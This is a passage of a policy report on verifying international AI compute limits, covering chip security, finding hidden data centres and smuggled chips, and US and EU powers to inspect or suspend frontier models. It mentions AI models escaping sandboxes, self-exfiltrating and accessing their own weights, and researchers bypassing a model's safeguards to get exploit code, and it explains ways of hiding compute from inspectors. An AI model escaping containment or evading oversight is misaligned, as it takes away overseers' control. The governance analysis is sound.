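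Tampering by the owner is a more serious problem for any check that relies on the chip itself. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited time alone with its chips can defeat their protections. Shavit's protocol relies on inspectors to notice the tampering afterwards, since most physical attacks leave damage that is hard to hide and the owner would have to tamper with many chips. Software attacks may leave no such damage. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official rating, and Baker and colleagues count 55 flaws disclosed in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's relevant technologies. Design flaws in a chip are often impossible to repair, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

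The third objection is that the state where the chips are designed could use them to spy on another state's data centres or disable them. China has reason to fear this from the United States if American companies design the chips and sign their firmware. The United States would have the same worry about verifying work done on chips from China's Huawei. Shavit recommends open-source security components that anyone can examine, and Baker and colleagues would also take a random sample of chips apart to compare them with the published design. These measures may not be enough, because researchers have built a back door that even an electron microscope could hardly detect. They changed only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits.

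Cankaya concludes that rivals should stop trying to build a complex chip that both can trust, because nuclear arms-control researchers had little success with much simpler electronics over three decades. In the MIRI design, a back door in one side's computer would show up as a disagreement with the other computers. Each side can use foreign AI chips for the heavy calculations, with a small computer that it trusts controlling what they receive. The small computer gives the AI chip the inputs but not the result that the owner declared, so a compromised chip lacks the information it needs to fake a matching result.

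This is the best available answer to the problem of back doors, but it works only if the machines don't share the same hidden flaw. Truly independent suppliers may be hard to find because one Taiwanese company makes almost all advanced processors. A regulator checking a company in its own country may already trust the chip's manufacturer, so it could use existing security features and records much sooner.

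### Switching chips off

If the parties cannot agree on any way to check a cluster's work, they can agree to keep it idle. Baker and colleagues list a temporary pause among the stronger demands a verifier could make after finding ambiguous signs of a violation. Inspectors can check a pause without access to code or data by counting the chips, sealing the racks and watching the electricity meter. Scher and Thiergart say more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

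A pause need not cover the whole site. About 800 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent use could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. An owner of 10,000 such chips who refused all monitoring could therefore show that it was staying below that level by leaving about 9,200 of them switched off. The site's power use would fall from about 10 megawatts to less than one, which would be difficult to fake.

Few owners would accept a pause except in a crisis or as a short-term measure. The seals and serial numbers also have to be reliable, because an owner could replace the chips with dummies and run the real ones elsewhere. A government that decided to leave the agreement could switch the chips back on within hours, although inspectors on site would notice at once.

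## Studies of whether hidden chips and data centres can be found

Inspectors, network taps and seals help only at sites the verifier knows about. A state could accept all of them at its declared data centres and train a forbidden model in a building that no inspector has visited. Researchers have used satellite images, electricity figures, sales estimates and smuggling cases to work out whether anyone would find such a building.

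### Why this check fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and sorted the measures by the problem each addresses: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, ensuring new chips go only to monitored sites, or finding existing chips outside the monitoring system. For each problem, they looked for a breaking point, the compute threshold below which the measures stop working.

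They found no clear number of chips below which monitoring stops working. Inspectors can watch each chip, however few a violation requires, and can cut power to the whole site as a last resort. Tracking new chips also works fairly well. Stealing enough of them in transit gets easier when a violation requires fewer, but tracking doesn't suddenly fail at any particular number. Monitoring and tracking both cost more as the threshold falls, because more owners come under the rules.

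Koopmanschap and Barten expect that most data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents can be found if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If owners are hiding their data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents remain undiscovered.

Sites of that size could seriously undermine an agreement. Running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the most permissive limit in any of the proposals, in under ten months. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

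### What a data centre looks like from outside

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the clearest outward sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment that data centres of three sizes need with what ordinary American commercial buildings have.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment |
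|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², but 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Central chillers serve 19% of commercial floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Outdoor units like those of a normal air conditioner | Packaged units on 43% of buildings |

Smaller data centres are harder to recognise from the outside. Ten thousand chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of tall cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small. With 1,000 chips, the chillers could belong to a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket. An installation of 100 chips fits in a shipping container with no distinctive features on the outside.

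The main test of these expectations used a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small sample, and a program that could find half of all small sites would miss all four one time in 16. A searcher also needs to know how often the program flags the wrong building. The United States has about six million commercial buildings, so wrongly flagging one in a thousand would produce about 6,000 false leads.

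People who look for data centres by eye use more clues. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public inventory of sites lists cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling equipment can be hard to see even when the owner has nothing to hide. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips give off more heat in less space.

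Its researchers also rarely search without some idea of where to look. They found a group of Amazon sites in Mississippi after reading in the news which county to search, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Once they have found a site, they can estimate its power fairly well from the number and size of the fans. Their estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of the available reference values. But when they mistook one type of cooling for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

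Heat-sensing satellites might help show whether a finished building is in use. The British company SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that its images show activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. These are a vendor's claims about monitoring known sites, and heat images don't identify the machines inside a building.

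Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because it uses about the same amount of power around the clock, while most buildings use less at night. A utility would certainly notice a customer using 10 megawatts, but that customer might be a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the lower threshold, investigators would also have to distinguish a hidden site from millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Combining electricity records with overhead images helps, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power.

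The other physical methods have narrower uses. A training cluster's heaviest traffic stays inside the building, so someone monitoring the internet would see little of it, and none if the owner disconnected the site. Ground sensors can detect the vibration of pumps and fans, even from an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby first, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

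### Hiding a site on purpose

Someone who wants to hide a data centre can remove most of these clues. A state can generate power on the site, so no utility has a record of it, and refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over. It can also put the chips inside a factory that already has cooling towers and a large power supply.

Getting rid of the heat is harder but possible. A 10-megawatt site would need about 240 litres of cooling water a second if the water warmed by 10 degrees. Returning that water to a river carrying 100 cubic metres a second would warm the river as a whole by about 0.02 degrees. A 100-megawatt site would warm it by a quarter of a degree, and a careful survey might detect the warming close to the outlet.

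Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would still be difficult, but they say concealment is under-investigated. The evidence from Clymer's program and Epoch AI's inventory concerns owners who were mostly not hiding, so neither gives a detection rate for a hostile state. A government could measure that rate by putting a few thousand chips in a disguised building and asking a team that knows only the region to find it.

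### Counting chips instead of buildings

A verifier can also subtract the chips it can account for from the number that manufacturers have sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The 852,000 held by the cloud company CoreWeave and the 550,000 held by xAI bring the total to 15.7 million.

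"Traced" also overstates the method's precision. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for this count starts from Nvidia's revenue and divides it among customers using analysts' estimates and companies' accounts. Nobody has followed serial numbers. CoreWeave publishes unusually detailed figures, but estimates of its holdings still range from 811,000 to 866,000, a difference large enough to fill five sites of 10,000.

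Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese companies have about 1.1 million, not counting smuggled chips. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller cloud companies, projects backed by national governments, firms such as Tesla, and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. The estimate covers only chips sold up to the end of 2025, and sales have grown since. Shipments of Google's chips through one supplier, Broadcom, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

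Knowing who owns chips is also much less useful than knowing where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that a company based in one country may keep its chips in another. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's inventory covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 per cent range from 30 to 79, so Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of only 15 per cent for the share of chips in identified facilities is now out of date. Epoch AI reports that in late November the inventory listed 96 sites with room for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, and that the largest site held 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

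The increase shows how much a small research group can find with public sources. It is weaker evidence that secret sites can be found, because Epoch AI relies heavily on company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases to discover sites. The missing half is not deliberately hidden. The inventory concentrates on the biggest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and many sites under 100 megawatts have attracted no attention.

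Drawing on customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. It also describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with a capacity of roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of that of the world's largest site. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the size of a large Chinese facility without an inspection, but we don't know how many others they have missed.

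### Smuggled chips

Smuggling shows how well chip tracking works when people have a strong reason to evade it. Traders have diverted large numbers of advanced AI chips to China through other countries despite US export controls.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock figures some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares its own estimates with those of CNAS and of an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives the middle estimate in H100-equivalents, with the range in brackets.

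| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk's builds on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's uses part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways, getting about 530,000 from chips that left legitimate supply chains and about 700,000 from chips on sale in China. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods share little.

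The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes, based partly on research into tax evasion, that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of it, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Public allegations of smuggling cover chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s in total, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of these.

In one of two large cases, an American indictment from 2026 accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion to a front company that was sending it on to China. The indictment traces $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025. The other case, which has not led to an indictment, concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has shown that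 the rest went to China.

The other prosecutions are much smaller. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. Later that year the Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty, and its plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. American prosecutors also brought cases over about 1,600 H100-equivalents that the Californian company ALX Solutions allegedly exported, and 400 older chips that passed through the Florida firm Janford Realtor.

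Paperwork checks have not stopped this trade. Allen, an analyst who testified before the science committee of the US House of Representatives, described smugglers who heard that inspectors were coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and stuck them on other machines. Trade statistics are harder for one smuggler to falsify because two countries compile them separately. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such a gap can suggest a smuggling route, but it can't be used to identify the buildings where the servers are kept.

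Many smuggled chips may be running openly, since selling them inside China is legal. They matter to a future agreement because no formal record connects them to an owner. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number smuggled would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 chips each. China could declare those chips if it joined an agreement, but a rival would have no reliable total to check the declaration against.

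### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Some researchers and legislators want chips to help prove where they are. Satellite navigation doesn't work well for this, because its signals barely penetrate buildings and are easy to fake. Most proposals, including one that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in 2024, rely on the time a message takes:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
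2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

If a chip takes t seconds to reply to a server and light travels at speed c, the chip can be at most c × t / 2 away from the server. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it. The chip could be in Malaysia, as its owner claims, but it can't be in mainland China. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. Using several servers in different places narrows down where the chip could be.

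The method locates a chip's secret key rather than the chip itself, so anyone who extracted the key could respond from a small device in Malaysia while the chip ran elsewhere. It is also too imprecise to identify a building, because ten kilometres of optical fibre adds only about a tenth of a millisecond to the round trip, less than the normal variation on many networks. A chip that never responds might be in a secret laboratory, in storage or broken.

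Location checks are best suited to catching chips that leave a country where they are supposed to stay. They do little about a state that takes its own chips off the internet and moves them to a military base, unless the chips also stop working without regular approval, as the licensing schemes for declared hardware would require. Chips sold without location checks would need a software update, which a smuggler has no reason to install.

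Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips, and required exporters to report any chips found in the wrong place. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification. That month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips made for the Chinese market had back doors or tracking functions. Nvidia denied that they did.

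Nvidia has since built its own version, software that estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, Reuters reported in December 2025. Customers choose whether to install it. The software can help a cloud company keep track of its chips, but customers who intend to divert chips will decline it. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers, according to an earlier Reuters report.

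### A shrinking target

The size at which detection fails would matter less if dangerous training always needed more hardware than that. But the requirement keeps falling, by the 3 to 60 times a year in the estimates that Barnett collects. If the yearly factor is g, the time until a task needs only one Nth of the chips is log N / log g years. For a task that takes 10,000 chips today and always has to finish in the same time, this gives:

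| Chips needed | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year | Site needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 years | 7 months | A building with ordinary chillers |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 13 months | One shipping container |

A patient violator doesn't have to wait for better methods. A thousand chips can do in ten months what 10,000 do in one.

Newer chips also do more computation with the same electricity, so a site can gain computing power without giving off more heat that could be detected from above. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts and will hold 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. At those densities, a 10-megawatt site would have about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 23,000 in 2028. A site just small enough to escape notice could then do nearly three times as much training as now, even if training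 methods did not improve.

People may learn that the limit has moved only through serious harm, because no one knows in advance how much compute a dangerous ability requires. Barnett therefore describes continued progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. He thinks controlling compute would probably stop working entirely if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to produce such an ability.

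### Training spread over many small sites

A violator might use distributed training instead of one large building. Separate clusters exchange updates only occasionally, so they can be far apart. Large companies have trained across several of their own sites for years, using dedicated fibre. More recent methods work over the ordinary internet.

Public demonstrations of distributed training are still small. In November 2024 the American company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using chips on three continents and a trillion tokens of text. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, these runs took about 6 × 10²² and 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The larger run is less than a hundredth the size of a current frontier run, but it is already about half of 10²⁴ FLOP,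 the strictest proposed limit.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers the threat of training distributed across small, unregistered clusters under a proposed agreement that would make owners register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster exactly at that limit would fit in a small room and, running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, would perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If no computing power were lost by distributing the work, five such clusters could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and fifty could perform 10²⁵.

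Some countermeasures work better at this scale than satellite searches. Barnett mentions a cap on the memory of unregistered clusters. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, and ordinary training needs around 16 bytes per parameter, so a cluster of that size has enough memory to train a model of about 80 billion parameters. A violator who wanted a bigger model would have to split it across sites, which needs far more communication. A lower cap would reduce the maximum model size but would also affect more universities and small companies.

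Internet providers could also look for regular data exchanges between clusters, though Barnett warns that competent adversaries might find ways to avoid detection. One update for a 72-billion-parameter model, compressed a hundredfold, is about 1.4 gigabytes, roughly the size of 40 minutes of video, and would be easy to hide among ordinary downloads. The people involved may be a bigger problem for a violator, because fifty sites need more locations, deliveries and repairs than one.

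### How much new chips, insiders and spies can make up for

A verifier may need to search for hidden chips only once if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory onwards. The hidden stock could then no longer grow, and it would shrink as chips failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible today because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC dominates both chip production and the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. In the worst case, governments could stop production altogether. A secret chip factory would also be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

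A fixed stock of chips becomes more useful as training methods improve. If training efficiency rose only threefold a year, 10,000 hidden chips could do two years from now what takes 90,000 today. Tracking chips therefore gives a verifier time to find hidden ones, but the amount of time depends on whether research continues. Monitoring researchers is one proposed way to slow research, though it has its own difficulties.

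Barnett adds that states expecting an agreement might stockpile chips beforehand. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but Huawei's factories are in China, so tracking their output would require China's consent. Tracking new production still looks much easier than finding chips that have already been sold.

Insiders might reveal sites that satellites cannot identify. If each person who knows about a site has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent with 200 people, but only 18 per cent with 20. Small sites are therefore harder to find in this way too. People in a military programme may also be carefully chosen and afraid of punishment, which would make the 1 per cent figure too high.

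Governments can also see records that researchers cannot. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI points out that insiders have much proprietary data. A regulator could require Nvidia and the server makers to report serial numbers and delivery addresses, which would remove much of the guesswork about who owns what. This would work best domestically and for exports from friendly countries.

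Intelligence services can combine satellite images with intercepted messages and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that these services may be able to find sites well below 10,000 H100-equivalents, but outsiders don't know whether they do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible count of China's chips. A government that wanted to rely on this ability in an agreement would have to assess it using classified evidence, and its partners would have to trust much of that assessment.

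Koopmanschap and Barten think progress may come more easily on monitoring known chips and tracking new ones than on detecting hidden ones, so they do not conclude that most research should go into detection. Barnett points out that most AI compute is still in relatively few large data centres, where a government could register it with little searching. Once large numbers of chips have spread to small owners, he thinks the spread may be effectively irreversible.

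## What existing law lets a regulator inspect and stop

A government usually knows where to find the AI companies in its own territory, and it can demand their records and fine them. As of December 2026, the European Union has the broadest standing powers to do this. California relies mainly on what companies report about themselves, and New York will do the same from January. The US federal government has no statute written for dangerous AI models, but in June it used export law to take two of them off the market within hours. None of these rules gives inspectors routine access to the machines that hold a model's weights.

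### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines it runs on. Securing the weights is therefore a legal duty, though the Act sets no technical standard for it.

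The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. It can go about this in steps:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. The developer has to give access through the usual programming interface or by other technical means, which can include source code.
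3. It can require the developer to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access for an evaluation.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

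These powers leave gaps in the oversight of containment. The articles that create them do not mention entering buildings, so officials can ask how a sandbox connects to the internet but have no express right to inspect it on site. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers can argue about how far it covers a model used only inside a company. This matters here because an unreleased research model did most of the damage in the July attack on Hugging Face.

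A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail on security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to protect unreleased weights against at least insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state, which is roughly RAND's SL3. They also agree to sandbox their models to prevent self-exfiltration and to report any theft of weights within five days of learning of it. The security commitments don't apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. Since open models trail closed ones by only a few months, a developer could soon drop the protection for many of its older models.

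### State laws in America

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights and handle the risk that a model used internally might evade oversight. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

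Each company thus writes the standard that the state holds it to. SB 53 gives officials no right to test a model or visit a site, and companies can choose whether to hire an outside assessor. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, because stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. The July attack hurt nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack.

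New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the Californian model. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which begin in 2028. An auditor could compare a company's practice with its published promises.

Until then, state officials depend mostly on companies' reports, employees who come forward and ordinary investigations. Such investigations can be productive, if California is right that OpenAI told the state's investigators about far more incidents than it had made public.

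### Voluntary review in Washington

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which the White House issued on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, deals with models that are good at hacking. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of this ability. The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

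The order sets no rules for companies' sandboxes or weight security, and a developer that does not take part breaks no law. One clause bars using the order to require a licence for new models.

In practice a company may find it hard to refuse. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wondered whether the government would use the review to impose "soft mandates". By late June, according to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*, the White House was limiting access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to partners it had vetted, a restriction that lasted for twelve days after the launch. AI Central also points out that a developer can cross the NSA's threshold without knowing where it is, because the criteria are secret.

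The White House Accord of 29 September is also voluntary. President Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump calls this approach "self-policing". An auditor who found a way out of a sandbox could tell the company, but the accord gives no official the power to order the company to fix it.

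### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The federal government had already shown in June that it could do much more than ask. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

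On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

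Two weeks later, Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified the shutdown. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but other researchers can repeat the test. If the result is right, other models could still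 have written the code after the shutdown. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it interrupts harmless programming work more often.

#### Whether access is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that certain exports now need a licence. It has often used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

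The letter cited two powers. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither provision states that a user who receives an answer to a prompt has received an export.

Lawyers have good reason to doubt that existing export controls cover remote access to software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

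Commerce could reply that a model's answers do carry technology abroad, because rivals can train their own models on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. Engineers can also reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more willing to call the authority plausible. He thinks export law fits model weights best, since whoever has the weights has the technology. But customers never receive the weights of a hosted model, so a control on weights alone would not have affected them. It would have applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

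A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. No general export rule for weights is in force to replace those controls. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

On containment, the episode shows only that a government can stop public use of a hosted model within hours if the company obeys. The order did not require Anthropic to secure the weights better, and the company's American staff could keep using both models.

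### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want a law made for this purpose. Lieu argues that in June the US government had to improvise with a trade rule that left it no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), now before the House of Representatives, would apply to a company if training its model used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering the model to others.

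These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. If the department found that such an incident had occurred, it could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the weights and activity records for investigators, tell users what was happening and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would have to check this through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review.

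A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to the department would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. The higher fine is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company that barely meets the earnings test, so it would be hard to treat as a business expense.

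The bill treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, which would trigger the department's powers. It sets no standard for sandboxes or weight security.

It also would not have covered much of what happened in 2026. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test. Lieu's posted draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the drafters could not have had that case in mind. The September escape might count, because it happened during training. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others, though the bill's definition of a covered system does not clearly exclude unreleased ones.

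The bill might not have permitted the June suspension. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness, but nobody had reported any harm, and a successful trick by testers probably does not count as a covered incident. Lieu could fix both problems by removing the exception for tests that affect outsiders and by allowing limited orders when evidence of danger is strong.

### After the November elections

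The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. The Senate has its own proposals, including a kill-switch bill from the Republican John Kennedy, but none had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. On 4 December the Associated Press still found no clear agreement on what a federal law should contain.

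Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If they vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto, they need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Trump opposes anything that might slow the industry, so the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

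Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state laws before a federal regulator is ready to take over. As introduced, it would bar states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

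Chip rules are moving faster. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed, the Singapore company facing the largest suspicions of chip smuggling, on its trade blacklist. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding further chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto.

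Congress can also inspect without passing a law, because its committees can subpoena records and question witnesses under oath. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours much stricter rules, suggests asking which models the leading companies are training and how much compute they are using. A verifier would want the same information at the start of any agreement. Lying to Congress is a crime, but sworn answers would not prove that the information was complete.

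### What an inspector could check

Each legal instrument opens different doors.

| Instrument | Documents | Staff | Tests of the model | Secure site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | On demand | Legal protection for whistleblowers | Yes, including source code | No express right |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework and company reports | Legal protection for whistleblowers | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | What the developer offers | What the developer offers | Voluntary, up to 30 days | No |
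| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | By subpoena | Testimony under oath | No express right | To check that a company obeyed an order |

Documents can show what a company intended. OpenAI's safety case for its September training run was mistaken, and an inspector who had read only that document would have been reassured. Raw logs are better evidence if neither staff nor agents can edit them. But someone has to know which logs exist and have time to read them, and the investigators of the July attack did not.

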